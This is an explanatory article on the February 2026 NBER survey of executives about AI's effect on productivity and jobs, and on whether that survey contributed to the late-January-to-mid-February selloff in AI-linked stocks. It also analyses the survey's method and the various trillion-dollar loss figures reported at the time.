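# The February 2026 NBER survey on AI and productivity, and the fall in AI-linked stocks

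## The claim that the survey helped sink AI stocks

In February 2026 the news site Asia Financial linked a fall in technology companies' share prices to a survey of company executives about artificial intelligence (AI). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey, which covered almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Over 80% of the firms reported that AI had had no impact on employment or productivity in the previous three years, although executives expected gains over the next three.

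The fall in share prices lasted from about 28 January to 13 February. Investors sold shares in the technology companies that were spending most on AI, and in software firms, insurance brokers and other businesses that AI might displace.

Asia Financial named the survey as one factor in the selloff, which it said had taken more than $1 trillion off AI-linked technology stocks by mid-February. The full text of its report was not available, so it is unclear whether the site claimed that the survey caused selling or only mentioned the two together. It is also unclear where the site got its figure, which was in wide circulation by then. Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026), in *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI*, a Bloomberg article of 15 February, put the loss at the big technology companies investing most in AI at more than $1 trillion, and the trade publication PYMNTS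 repeated the number in *AI Worries Erase $1 Trillion From Big Tech Firms*. Wittenstein and Vlastelica discussed many causes of the selling, but the survey was not among them.

Such a survey could plausibly affect share prices. Technology companies build data centres in the expectation that other firms will pay to use AI. Those firms will keep paying, and pay more, only if AI lets them produce more or spend less. If it does neither, the data centres will earn too little, and shares in the companies that built them will be worth less than investors had thought. A survey of the customers tests whether AI is raising their output or cutting their costs. Bloom, who co-wrote the survey, drew the connection to investment publicly. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Bloom, 2026), the slides for a talk on 19 February, put $650 billion of investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft under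 the heading "The Big Bet on AI Productivity".

### What the terms mean

Market value is a company's share price multiplied by its number of shares. A company with 1 billion shares trading at $100 has a market value of $100 billion. If the price drops to $83, its market value drops to $83 billion, and journalists report that $17 billion has vanished. No one has paid out that sum. The calculation applies the latest traded price to every share, though most shareholders may not have traded. According to Reuters' *Big tech stocks lose billions as AI spending fears hit valuations* (2026), Microsoft's shares had dropped about 17% since the start of the year by Friday 13 February, reducing its market value by roughly $613 billion to about $2.98 trillion. This implies a starting value of about $3.59 trillion.

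Any such total depends on which companies it includes and the date it starts from. A trillion dollars is also less extraordinary than it sounds when single companies are worth three times as much. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, reported that companies on the Nasdaq, the American exchange where many technology firms list their shares, lost over $4 trillion in one week in November 2026.

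Capital spending is money that a company spends on assets it will use for years, which for these companies are mostly chips and data centres. The company pays at once, but accountants spread the cost over the asset's working life as depreciation, so heavy capital spending can use up a company's cash well before it noticeably lowers reported profit. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud and data-centre businesses, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta. Wittenstein and Vlastelica put the four companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at more than $600 billion. Alphabet alone was aiming for $175 billion to $185 billion, far more than analysts had estimated, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Asian shares falter as global tech selloff spooks investors* (2026), a Reuters story.

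The survey is a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation that circulates such papers for discussion and comment before journal peer review. Working papers often change, and Yotzov and colleagues revised this one in March. In the revised version, more than 90% of firms reported no effect on employment and 89% reported none on productivity, according to People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs*. That is why some articles on the survey give 80% and others 90%. The lack of peer review has some bearing on whether the results are right but almost none on whether they moved share prices, since traders act on whatever is public.

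In a bubble, prices are well above what expected future profits can justify. Nobody can observe expected future profits, so two people can disagree about whether a share price is a bubble without either making an error of fact. People usually defend high technology share prices by pointing to the companies' enormous profits, but an analyst whom Fortune (2026) quoted in March answered that "the bubble actually may be in the earnings themselves." On that view, a price can look modest beside this year's profit and still be far too high, because demand for AI may fall short and the profit may not last. Some readers took the survey as support for the view that AI stocks were in a bubble. The economist Storm cited it in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which argued that the AI bubble "is about to pop".

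### Two fears that pull in different directions

Investors in February had two separate worries about AI, and the survey bears on them in opposite ways.

One was a fear that AI would take business from existing companies. Wittenstein and Vlastelica traced a series of falls to announcements of new AI products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released tools for lawyers and financial researchers, and shares in companies serving those trades dropped. Shares in insurance brokers fell after the launch of a program tied to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A product from Altruist, a small startup, lowered shares in wealth managers such as Charles Schwab, and a press release from a former karaoke company with under $2 million in quarterly revenue sent logistics stocks down. In *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path*, published by Bloomberg on 5 February, Ford and Reinicke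 (2026) wrote that this fear, not worry about a bubble, had set off that week's rout, though they also described the anxiety as still largely hypothetical.

The other was a fear that the hyperscalers' capital spending would never earn enough to justify its cost. It became prominent in late January, when several of the companies published quarterly results and investors who had been content to wait for a payoff wanted to know when it would come. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the bank UBS, whom Wittenstein and Vlastelica quoted, calculated that capital spending would take almost 100% of the hyperscalers' cash flow from operations, compared with a ten-year average of 40%, with outside debt and new shares increasingly funding the rest.

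Both fears reflected a change of mood. Until recently, according to Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, most people had assumed that surging productivity and lower labour costs would raise firms' valuations. By the end of February traders called the newer attitude the "AI scare trade". Gulf Times' *‘AI scare trade’ grips markets amid spending, disruption concerns* traced it to selling in industries such as trucking that nobody had previously connected with AI.

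Julia Wang, an investment officer at Nomura, told Bloomberg that the two worries contradict each other: "Those two things can't be true at the same time." This seems too strong. AI could ruin many software firms while competition among AI suppliers kept prices so low that the hyperscalers never recovered their costs, and customers would then get most of the benefit. Both fears could also be right if the damage to software firms arrived before the revenue from data centres did. Wang's remark is partly right, though, because a single piece of evidence about how well AI works will usually strengthen one fear and weaken the other.

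Firms that have gained nothing from AI have little reason to spend more on it, so the survey should deepen the fear that AI spending won't earn a return, and weigh on the hyperscalers. It should also calm the fear that AI will displace existing businesses, and reassure software shareholders, because a technology that has left productivity unchanged at four firms in five does not look ready to replace an insurance broker. If the survey did move prices, one would expect the hyperscalers to fall and the software firms to recover, but both fell in the selloff.

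One objection is that the executives were reporting on the past three years, while the legal and financial tools that alarmed investors were only days or weeks old. An investor could have accepted all the survey's numbers and still sold software shares, believing the new tools were fundamentally different from earlier ones, but would have been selling despite the survey.

The two fears are hard to separate in Microsoft's case, because it sells software that AI agents might replace and is also among the largest spenders on data centres. Reuters attributed its 17% fall to risks to its AI business and to competition from Google's Gemini model and Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent, in a story that opened with doubts about the returns on AI spending. The share price alone doesn't show how much of the fall came from each fear.

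### How a cause gets attached to a price move

News agencies report on the stock market every trading day, often within an hour or two of the close, and readers expect the report to explain what happened. The reporter knows how far prices moved, has the day's news and can call a few strategists, but cannot know how prices would have moved without a given piece of news. The explanation is therefore a judgement, usually an informed one, about what was on investors' minds, and it is rarely tested afterwards.

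*Asian markets extend global retreat as tech worries build* (2026), an AFP report published by Free Malaysia Today on 6 February, listed weak American employment figures among the reasons for the selloff. Job openings were at their lowest since 2020, and companies had announced more job cuts than in any January since 2009. Stocks fell again six days later, and Dennis DeBusschere, a strategist at 22V Research, suggested in a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore that strong employment figures might have contributed by making investors worry about financial conditions. Both explanations are plausible, since weak figures threaten company sales and strong ones can keep interest rates high, but if either kind of news can explain a fall, neither explanation tells the reader much. DeBusschere also called that day's move a broad deleveraging, meaning that investors were selling to reduce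 borrowing, but still attributed the outsized role to AI.

Reuters reported on 5 February, in a story carried by Free Malaysia Today, that Anthropic's legal tool had triggered a selloff that had wiped out about $830 billion since 28 January. But an AFP report that The Jakarta Post (2026) also ran on 5 February dated the tool's announcement to Tuesday, 3 February, so some of the losses came before the announcement. The tool may well have made the selling worse, as several reporters thought, but it cannot have caused those earlier losses.

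Deutsche Bank told clients on 16 February that the falls were a readjustment of expectations that had perhaps been too optimistic (Fortune, 2026). If that is correct, prices would have come down at some point anyway, and the news that came out around that time had little to do with it.

The closest precedent for Asia Financial's claim dates from August 2025. Technology shares fell after a report from an initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by 3.5%, and the software company Palantir fell by nearly 10%. Fortune (2025) wrote that the selloff "appeared to be sparked in part" by the report, and also mentioned that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned of a possible bubble. The Law Gazette, a British magazine for solicitors, later described the MIT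 report as a study "credited with wiping a trillion dollars" from AI stocks, without Fortune's qualifications "appeared" and "in part" or any mention of Altman.

A document can still move a market. Late in February 2026, Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published an imagined scenario in which AI takes business away from long-established companies. The Kent Clark Center counted it among the catalysts of a further selloff, and Gulf Times likewise said a gloomy research memo had been enough to push down the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. But Citrini's scenario frightened people by imagining AI that worked extremely well, which is nearly the opposite of what the executives reported.

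### Three questions

The dates cast doubt on Asia Financial's claim that the survey helped sink AI stocks. The working paper is dated 16 February, after the last trading day of the decline. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026), an early and widely read article on the survey, appeared in Fortune on 17 February. The survey could have contributed to the earlier losses only if its results had already reached investors some other way.

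Investors and economists could read the survey as a sign of a bubble, as Storm did, or as the ordinary delay between buying a technology and learning to use it. Which reading is right matters even if no one sold a share because of the survey. A firm that saw no gain by early 2026 might have seen one by the end of the year. The hyperscalers' spending has to earn its return from customers over many years, and economists have continued to measure those customers' productivity since the survey.

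## What the survey asked and what executives answered

Yotzov and colleagues added a short set of questions about AI to four existing business surveys. Each is a panel, meaning that it surveys the same companies repeatedly, and central banks run three of them. In slides for a March talk, Bloom (2026) explained that central banks were interested because people who set interest rates need to know whether AI's effect is 10%, 1% or 0.1%. Even a fairly rough survey can distinguish between effects of such different sizes.

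### The four panels

The American answers come from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta started in 2014. About 1,000 executives respond each month, and the AI questions went out in November 2025. Between November and January, the Bank of England put the questions to its Decision Maker Panel of British firms with ten or more employees. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, received answers from about 2,500 firms in January 2026, and its panel is open to businesses with as few as one employee. Macquarie University, which set up the Australian panel in 2024, collected answers from 602 firms between 1 and 8 December. The total across the four countries was nearly 6,000, which leaves somewhat under 2,000 for Britain.

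Anyone can claim to be a chief executive in a paid online survey, and Yotzov and colleagues cite research that found impostors made up as much as 80% of respondents. The organisers of the American and British surveys recruit by telephone, check each person's position and company, and do not pay respondents. Chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers make up about 70% of respondents in the American panel, 87% in the Australian one and over 90% in the other two. Nearly two-thirds of the British respondents are finance directors.

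The American, British and German results are weighted so that large employers count for more than small ones, which means "91% of firms" is closer to "firms employing 91% of the workers". The Australian results are unweighted. For the four-country average, the researchers weighted each country by its number of responses, so Germany supplies roughly two-fifths of the average and the United States only about a sixth, although the American economy is several times larger. This makes little difference to the results for the past three years, which are similar in both countries, but it changes the forecasts a good deal.

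### The wording of the questions

Executives first saw a list of technologies and ticked those that their business was using. The list included text generation with large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), visual content creation, data or image processing with machine learning, robotics, and autonomous vehicles. So "AI" in this survey includes much that existed long before ChatGPT.

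The survey next asked executives how adopting these technologies had affected their number of employees and their "volume of sales per employee" (the paper's measure of labour productivity) over the past three years. It also asked what effect they expected over the next three years. Executives chose among five answers: a rise of more than 5%, a smaller rise, no impact, a smaller fall, or a fall of more than 5%. To calculate averages, Yotzov and colleagues counted the large effects as 7.5% up or down, the small ones as 2.5%, and "no impact" as zero.

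Sales per employee is a reasonable measure because an executive is likely to know both sales and headcount. But it can miss gains. If AI saves an accounts department ten hours a week and the firm neither sells more nor cuts staff, sales per employee don't change. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that executives perceive larger gains than those measured, probably because revenue takes time to rise.

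### How much firms use AI

Across the four countries, 69% of firms were using at least one of the listed technologies. Text generation was the most common, at 41%, while 9% of firms used robotics and 3% used autonomous vehicles. When the British panel answered the same question between February and April 2025, 61% of firms used some form of AI. By the winter, the share had risen to 71%.

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on who answers and what counts as AI. Yotzov and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau's business survey found 18% adoption in December 2025, compared with 78% in the American panel a month earlier. The Census figure counts every business equally, and most businesses are small. Yotzov and colleagues added in their February version that the people who fill in the Census form are typically not executives and may not know what the firm uses.

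The average of 1.5 hours a week, which many news stories repeated, is for executives' own use of AI at work, not their staff's. About 28% of executives did not use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five hours. In Britain, 15% of chief executives used AI for more than five hours a week, compared with 3% of finance directors. So the person judging AI's effect on a British firm often uses it very little, but does see the firm's sales and payroll figures.

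### What executives saw in the past three years

| | All four | US | Britain | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 69% | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% |
| Executives' own use, hours a week | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| No effect on employment | over 90% | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% |
| No effect on productivity | 89% | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% |
| Average past effect on productivity | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% |
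| Average past effect on employment | 0.00% | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% |
| Expected effect on productivity | +1.44% | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% |
| Expected effect on employment | −0.68% | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% |
| Expected effect on output | +0.76% | +1.06% | +0.50% | +0.81% | +0.96% |

The past and expected effects in the table are each three-year totals, not annual figures. The past effects are tiny almost everywhere. In Britain, where the researchers could break the results down by industry, information and communications firms reported the largest average productivity gain, 0.8%, followed by professional and scientific firms at 0.5%. Construction firms reported almost none.

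Firms that do not use AI raise the share reporting no effect on productivity a little, but most firms that use AI also reported none. Yotzov and colleagues do not report users' answers separately, but the published figures imply a minimum. Across all firms, 89% answered "no impact" and 31% do not use AI. Even if every non-user gave that answer, the other 58 percentage points must come from the 69% of firms that do use AI, so at least 84% of users reported no effect. The same calculation gives at least 88% for the United States.

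Australia is the exception, with the lowest adoption of the four countries and the largest reported gains. By the same calculation, as many as a third of its AI users may have noticed a change in productivity. The paper doesn't explain why. The Australian panel is the newest and smallest, and it gives small and large firms equal weight, so the difference may not mean much.

### How most firms can report zero and the average still rise

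Newspapers reported that AI had done nothing for nine firms in ten. The paper also gives an average productivity gain of 0.29%. The two results are compatible, as a simple example shows. Take 100 firms of equal weight, of which 90 report no impact on productivity, nine report a small gain and one reports a large gain. With the paper's scoring, the average is

(90 × 0% + 9 × 2.5% + 1 × 7.5%) ÷ 100 = 0.3%

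which is almost exactly the published figure. The ten firms that noticed something gained 3% on average. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary for general readers, is easy to misread here, because it mentions the 0.29% in a sentence about the minority of firms that did report effects. The figure is the average over all firms, including the great majority at zero.

The average also depends on what "no impact" means. If each of the 90 firms reporting no impact had gained 0.5%, too little to distinguish from ordinary business fluctuations, their executives would still have given the same answer, but the true average would be 0.75%, two and a half times the measured one. The way large gains are scored also matters. A firm whose sales per employee rose by 20% because of AI counts as 7.5%, the same as one that gained 6%.

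Even 0.75% over three years would be only about a quarter of a percentage point a year. The survey gives a fairly firm answer on the order of magnitude, which is what Bloom wanted: by the start of 2026, executives put the effect well below 1%. Their estimate has since grown, at least in Britain. According to *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026), the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) put the British panel's estimate for the past three years at around 0.5%.

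### What executives and employees expected

The same executives expected AI to have much larger effects by the end of 2028. On average, they forecast that it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.44% over three years and reduce employment by 0.68%. The researchers added the two together to get a forecast rise in output of about 0.76%, since output depends on both the number of workers and how much each one produces.

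About 60% of firms still forecast no effect on productivity, 25% a gain of less than 5% and 12% a gain of more than 5%, which leaves about 3% expecting a loss. Under the paper's scoring, these shares give an average gain of about 1.45%, of which 0.9 percentage points come from the 12% of firms in the top band. The average therefore depends heavily on counting "more than 5%" as 7.5%. If those firms expected 10%, it would be 1.75%, and if they expected 6%, it would be about 1.3%.

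American executives were the most optimistic, at 2.25%, but the international average gives them less weight than the US share of the world economy warrants. This affects the paper's estimate of job losses. Yotzov and colleagues calculate that a 0.7% cut would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. But American executives forecast a cut of 1.19%, which would be about 1.9 million jobs in the United States alone, where roughly 160 million people are in work. Based on the executives' own forecasts, the total for the four countries should be higher than the published figure.

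The Bank of England asked some of the British firms that expected to cut jobs how they would do it. They expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people rather than from dismissals.

Expectations were also rising. Early in 2025 British executives had forecast that AI would raise productivity by 1.5% and cut employment by 0.8% over three years. By the winter they expected a 1.9% rise in productivity and a 1.4% cut in employment. Investors who read only that nine in ten firms had seen no effect missed these higher forecasts, which are encouraging for companies that sell AI but worrying for some of the people who work with it.

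In December 2025 the researchers asked about 3,000 American workers the same questions about AI's effects, through a separate monthly survey of working arrangements. The workers thought AI had already raised productivity at their firms by 0.49%, twice the American executives' figure. They expected a future productivity gain of 0.9%, smaller than the executives expected, and a rise in employment of about 0.5% from AI. News stories usually compared the workers' employment forecast with the 0.7% cut that executives expected across all four countries, but the fairer comparison is with American executives, who expected a 1.2% cut.

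Executives decide how many people to hire, so their employment forecast probably deserves more weight, though neither group has a record of predicting AI's effects. Yotzov and colleagues argue that the executives are good forecasters in general, because firms in the American and British panels that predict faster growth in sales and employment tend to grow faster over the following year. In one of their charts, firms that predicted an extra percentage point of sales growth achieved about half a point more on average. That is useful evidence about forecasts of next year's sales, but much weaker support for a three-year forecast about a technology that was changing every few months. They themselves call such forecasting "a deeply challenging prediction problem".

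### What changed between February and March

Yotzov and colleagues revised the abstract from "over 80%" of firms seeing no impact to "nine-in-ten" without changing the data. The body of their February version already contained the higher percentages, along with the same national results, averages and forecasts.

The paper does not explain the new wording. The first abstract may have been worded cautiously, or it may have counted something different, since it referred to firms reporting no impact "on either employment or productivity". If 91% of firms saw no effect on employment and 89% saw none on productivity, then between 80% and 89% saw neither effect, depending on how many firms saw both. "Over 80%" would be correct for that combined share, and "nine-in-ten" for each question separately.

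Most of the changes made the paper's claims more careful. The February version presented "the first representative international data" on firms' use of AI, and the March version offers "new evidence". In February the authors wrote that the expected productivity gain could imply a reversal of the long decline in productivity growth. In March they called it a sizable improvement on a weak period, if the forecast proved correct. They also warned that the employment forecast leaves out jobs that might appear if AI made people richer and they spent more.

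The paper by Yotzov and colleagues has had thirteen authors since February. An early repost of the NBER listing shows only eight, probably because someone shortened the list. In late August 2026 the NBER was still distributing the March revision. The Atlanta Fed issued the paper in its own series on 24 March with the old abstract.

### What the answers can support

To say how AI has affected sales per employee, an executive has to compare the firm's actual results with what they would have been without AI, which nobody observes. Over three years, sales also depend on demand, competitors, new products and staff turnover, so an effect of 1% or 2% would be hard to detect even with the firm's accounts. An answer of "no impact" is best read as meaning that the executive could not see one.

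Executives may overestimate AI's effect if they championed an expensive AI project, or underestimate it if their staff use chatbots without telling anyone. Yotzov and colleagues show that their American and British panels have closely tracked national output and employment for years. This is good evidence that the panels resemble the wider economy, but it does not test whether executives can separate AI's contribution from that of other factors.

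The panels also contain only existing firms, so the survey will miss AI's largest effects if they come through new companies that build their business around it or through the failure of older ones. The questions covered only the effects of a firm's own AI adoption, but a software firm could lose customers to a competitor's AI without having adopted any itself. This limits what the survey can show about the fear that AI would take business from established companies.

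The researchers did not ask what firms were paying for AI, whether they used free or paid products, or whether they planned to spend more, and they collected no data on AI suppliers' revenue or share prices. For an investor in the hyperscalers, this missing financial data is the survey's most important gap. The share of British firms using AI rose by ten percentage points in less than a year, even though nearly nine in ten reported no effect on productivity. Across all four countries, 75% of executives expected their firms to be using AI over the next three years.

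## How much was lost, by which companies and when

Most of the fall in AI-linked shares happened in the three weeks before the survey came out on 16 February. The shares fell in steps, each involving different companies and causes, and reporters explained each one as it happened.

### Microsoft's results, 28 to 30 January

Microsoft published its quarterly results after trading closed on Wednesday 28 January. It reported record spending on AI and slower growth in its cloud business, which rents out computing power and has to earn back much of that spending. The next day its shares fell 10%, their biggest drop since March 2020. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026) ranked the $357 billion loss as the second-largest one-day loss in stock market history. The largest was Nvidia's $593 billion in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched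 a low-cost AI model.

On the same day, Semafor's *Tech stocks fall on AI spending jitters* (2026) attributed the fall to doubts about how long AI spending would take to pay off, though an analyst it quoted thought it far too early to say AI shares had peaked. Meta's shares rallied even though it had also announced more capital spending than investors expected, because its revenue was growing strongly. Investors seem to have worried about the spending mainly where they could not see matching revenue.

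Reuters put Microsoft's loss in market value between New Year and 13 February at $613 billion. The fall on 29 January, two and a half weeks before the NBER issued the survey, accounted for 58% of that.

### Anthropic's legal tool and the software rout, 30 January to 5 February

On Friday 30 January Anthropic released 11 plugins, add-ons that let its Claude Cowork agent do specialised office work. Goodman writes in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* that the legal plugin reviews contracts, tracks compliance and sorts non-disclosure agreements. American shares rose the following Monday on good factory figures. AFP dated Anthropic's announcement to Tuesday 3 February, perhaps because share prices reacted that day.

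On Tuesday, shares in companies that sell legal and financial information fell sharply. According to *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star, LegalZoom lost 19.7%, FactSet 10.5% and Morningstar 9%. The Dutch publisher Wolters Kluwer lost about 13%. RELX, the British owner of the legal database LexisNexis, lost 14% and was heading for its worst day since 1988. Goodman reports that Thomson Reuters fell about 15%. Investors had doubted some of these companies long before Anthropic's announcement. RELX shares had almost halved since the previous February.

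The wider market fell only slightly. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 2/3/2026* (2026) recorded falls of 0.8% in the S&P 500 and 1.4% in the Nasdaq composite, an index of shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, though most companies in the S&P 500 rose. Nvidia and Microsoft each fell almost 3%, Amazon 1.8% and Alphabet 1.2%. Malay Mail (2026) attributed the day's losses to worries about competition for software makers and called the legal tool "one catalyst".

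Ford and Reinicke noted that the launch announcement ran to only four paragraphs and that few people thought the tool would change the industry by itself. Investors were extrapolating from the tool to what might follow. Jackson Ader of the bank KeyBanc suggested that tools for sales, marketing or finance could come next. Salesforce and ServiceNow, two of the largest software makers, had neither missed their earnings targets nor reported losing customers to AI.

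Wednesday's biggest loser was the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), which dropped 17.3% although its profit and revenue forecast both beat expectations. Varghese, in *Global stocks slide as trillion-dollar tech sell-off deepens, AI fears unsettle many*, attributed the fall to AMD's share price, which had doubled in a year and left little room for disappointment. The S&P 500 lost 0.5%, its fifth fall in six sessions (Choe, 2026, *S&P rings up 5th loss in 6 days*, Associated Press). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies that is less weighted towards technology, rose 0.5%.

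The S&P 500's software and services index fell 4.6% on Thursday 5 February, its seventh daily fall in a row, according to CBA Newsroom's *Wall Street ends sharply down as AI worries weigh* (2026). So the slide began on 28 January, two days before Anthropic released its plugins.

### Alphabet, Amazon and the Asian markets, 4 to 6 February

Alphabet announced its plan to spend up to $185 billion in 2026 after trading closed on Wednesday 4 February. Its shares fell more than 6% in late trading, then recovered almost completely and ended Thursday only 0.55% lower. CBA Newsroom blamed the plan for the Nasdaq's 1.59% fall on Thursday, which took the index to its lowest close since November. That explanation is a little odd, since Alphabet's own shares ended the day only slightly lower. Investors may have expected Alphabet's rivals to match its spending, or software shares may have fallen again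 for unrelated reasons.

Amazon forecast that its capital spending would rise by more than 50%, to about $200 billion, and its shares fell about 12% over the week. Wittenstein and Vlastelica reported that by the middle of the month Amazon was on its longest losing streak in about 20 years. The Decoder calculated in *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had together lost $950 billion after reporting their results.

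Asian markets fell on Thursday too. The Kospi, South Korea's main share index, lost nearly 4%, and the memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix fell 5.9% and 6.7%. *Foreign investors pull from Asian stocks as AI-driven tech rout spreads* (Dogra, 2026) reports that foreign investors sold $9.79 billion more in shares than they bought across seven Asian markets in the week ending 6 February, compared with about $3.9 billion in the whole of January. These figures measure money withdrawn from the markets, not a fall in market value.

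Foreign investors withdrew $7.48 billion from South Korea and $3.43 billion from Taiwan, both markets with many chipmakers. Together, these withdrawals exceeded the net outflow from all seven markets. Foreigners put $897 million into India that week, after a trade deal with the United States, and smaller sums into Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines. Vietnam was the only other market with a net outflow.

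Dogra attributed the fall to concern about AI capital spending. Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers receive much of the money that American companies spend, so their shares could fall if investors thought that those companies could not keep spending at that rate. Investors also had profits to take, as Korean shares had risen by more than 20% since New Year, and Nomura's analysts warned of crowded positions, meaning that too many investors held the same few stocks. The alarm passed quickly. The Kospi rose 3.1% on 12 February, a very bad day for shares in New York, and Asian shares slipped from record highs on 13 February, according to Business Recorder's *Asian shares step back from record as tech jitters return, bonds rally* (2026).

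### From insurance brokers to freight, 9 to 13 February

American shares also recovered for a few days. Edwards (2026) reported in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn't derail the AI bull* that the S&P 500 closed just below its all-time high on Monday 9 February, helped by good company results. The index gained 2.1% between its closes on 5 and 11 February. Analysts at J.P. Morgan told clients that software share prices reflected worst-case scenarios unlikely to come true within three to six months, because companies buy business software on multi-year contracts and find it expensive to replace.

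Fear of disruption then moved on to other industries. Shares of insurance brokers, wealth managers and logistics companies fell in turn, each after the announcement of a new AI product. Wittenstein and Vlastelica also list real estate services, but do not link that industry's fall to a particular product. Freight companies were the last to fall. On 12 February the Danish logistics group DSV fell 10.5% and Deutsche Post 4.9%. In a broker's note, *AI Fears Rattle Wall Street as Selling Sweeps Across Asset Classes*, Rivkin attributed DSV's fall to the same worry that had already hit software and finance.

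Investors were also still worried about the returns on AI spending. On Tuesday 10 February, UBS lowered its recommendation on technology stocks from attractive to neutral, partly because it thought the hyperscalers could not keep increasing their spending so fast.

Thursday 12 February was the worst day of that week. The S&P 500 fell 1.6% to 6,832.76, the Nasdaq composite 2% and the Dow 1.3% (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). AppLovin, which sells software for advertising in mobile apps, lost 19.7% after reporting a higher profit than analysts had expected. It had already lost 32.2% since New Year, so it closed down about 46% for the year.

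Other large falls that day came from concern about profit margins. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, dropped 12.3%, or about $40 billion, after warning that its margins would shrink. Memory chips had become expensive because AI data centres were buying so many. Business Recorder linked Apple's 5% fall to the same concern. High memory prices are a sign of strong demand for AI hardware, so these losses don't fit the idea that AI was about to replace Cisco or that AI spending was declining.

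In the Reuters report *Tech, software rout drags Wall Street lower*, Dikshit and Agarwal (2026) also mentioned strong employment figures, which had reduced hopes of an interest rate cut. This is unlikely to have been the main reason for the fall. If investors had been selling shares because they expected higher interest rates, the yield on US government bonds should have risen. Instead, the ten-year yield fell from 4.18% to 4.10% as people bought bonds for safety.

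The next day, Swissinfo quoted Nick Ferres of Vantage Point Asset Management as saying that software stocks were "trading like banks in 2008". The comparison fits the market's mood better than the companies' finances, since AppLovin had just announced a larger profit, while banks in 2008 were running out of money.

The market as a whole fell only about 2% between the close on 2 February and the close on 12 February, as measured by the S&P 500, and it ended slightly above its level of a week earlier. Some companies in the index lost a fifth of their value, but gains in others offset much of this. On 12 February, Walmart rose 3.8% and McDonald's rose 2.7%, as investors moved money out of technology and into grocery and fast-food companies.

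### What the trillion-dollar totals count

At least eight totals for the losses had been reported by 16 February or can be calculated from published figures. One of them involves an exchange-traded fund, which holds a basket of shares and itself trades on a stock exchange.

| Loss | Source and date | Companies | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $830 billion | Reuters story in Free Malaysia Today, 5 February | Not listed | Since 28 January |
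| Almost $1 trillion | Ford and Reinicke, 5 February | Software stocks in an iShares exchange-traded fund | Seven days |
| More than $1 trillion | Varghese, 5 February | "AI-linked technology stocks", not listed | "This week" |
| $950 billion | The Decoder, 6 February | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Since each company's results |
| About $2 trillion | J.P. Morgan, in Edwards, 10 February | Software companies | From the peak, in a 12-month fall |
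| More than $1 trillion | Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 15 February | Big technology companies investing most in AI | About two weeks |
| Nearly $1.5 trillion | Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 15 February | Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta | Since 28 January, or since a later peak |
| $1.39 trillion | Sum of five losses in Reuters, 16 February | Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia, Alphabet | New Year to 13 February |

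The four best-known totals ($830 billion, almost $1 trillion, more than $1 trillion and $2 trillion) can't meaningfully be added together because they count some of the same losses. Microsoft, for example, is both a software company and one of the biggest spenders on AI. Its loss of $357 billion on 29 January falls within the periods covered by the $830 billion, almost $1 trillion and $2 trillion totals. If all three include Microsoft, that one day accounts for about $1.07 trillion of the nearly $5 trillion sum.

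The starting dates are as much of a problem as the lists of companies. Wittenstein and Vlastelica reached nearly $1.5 trillion by measuring Microsoft and Amazon from 28 January, but they measured Alphabet from a recent peak and Meta from the rally after its results. Measuring from a peak always gives the largest possible loss. Alphabet was 11% below its peak in mid-February, but by Reuters' figures it had lost only $88 billion since New Year, which is very little for a company of its size. The sum of Reuters' figures has a different weakness as a measure of fears about AI spending, because $256 billion of it comes from Apple, which is not a hyperscaler.

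Some reports misstated or omitted the period over which the $2 trillion was lost. J.P. Morgan's analysts were describing a 34% fall from the peak, the largest 12-month fall outside a recession in more than 30 years, which had cut software's share of the S&P 500 from 12% to 8.4%. Edwards quoted that passage in full, but wrote in his introduction that the $2 trillion had been lost "last week". On 16 February, Pringle (2026), in *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout*, gave the sum without a period in an article about the previous fortnight. Ford and Reinicke put the loss over seven days at about half that amount. The two figures don't cover exactly the same companies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that software firms lost about half of the $2 trillion before the February selloff began.

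Wittenstein and Vlastelica's first total is the best match for Asia Financial's figure, because the amount is the same, the date is right and the companies are much the same. Varghese's wording is almost identical to Asia Financial's, but his article in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News appeared on 5 February and covered a single week. Asia Financial could have combined the two, or taken the number from one of the many outlets that repeated it.

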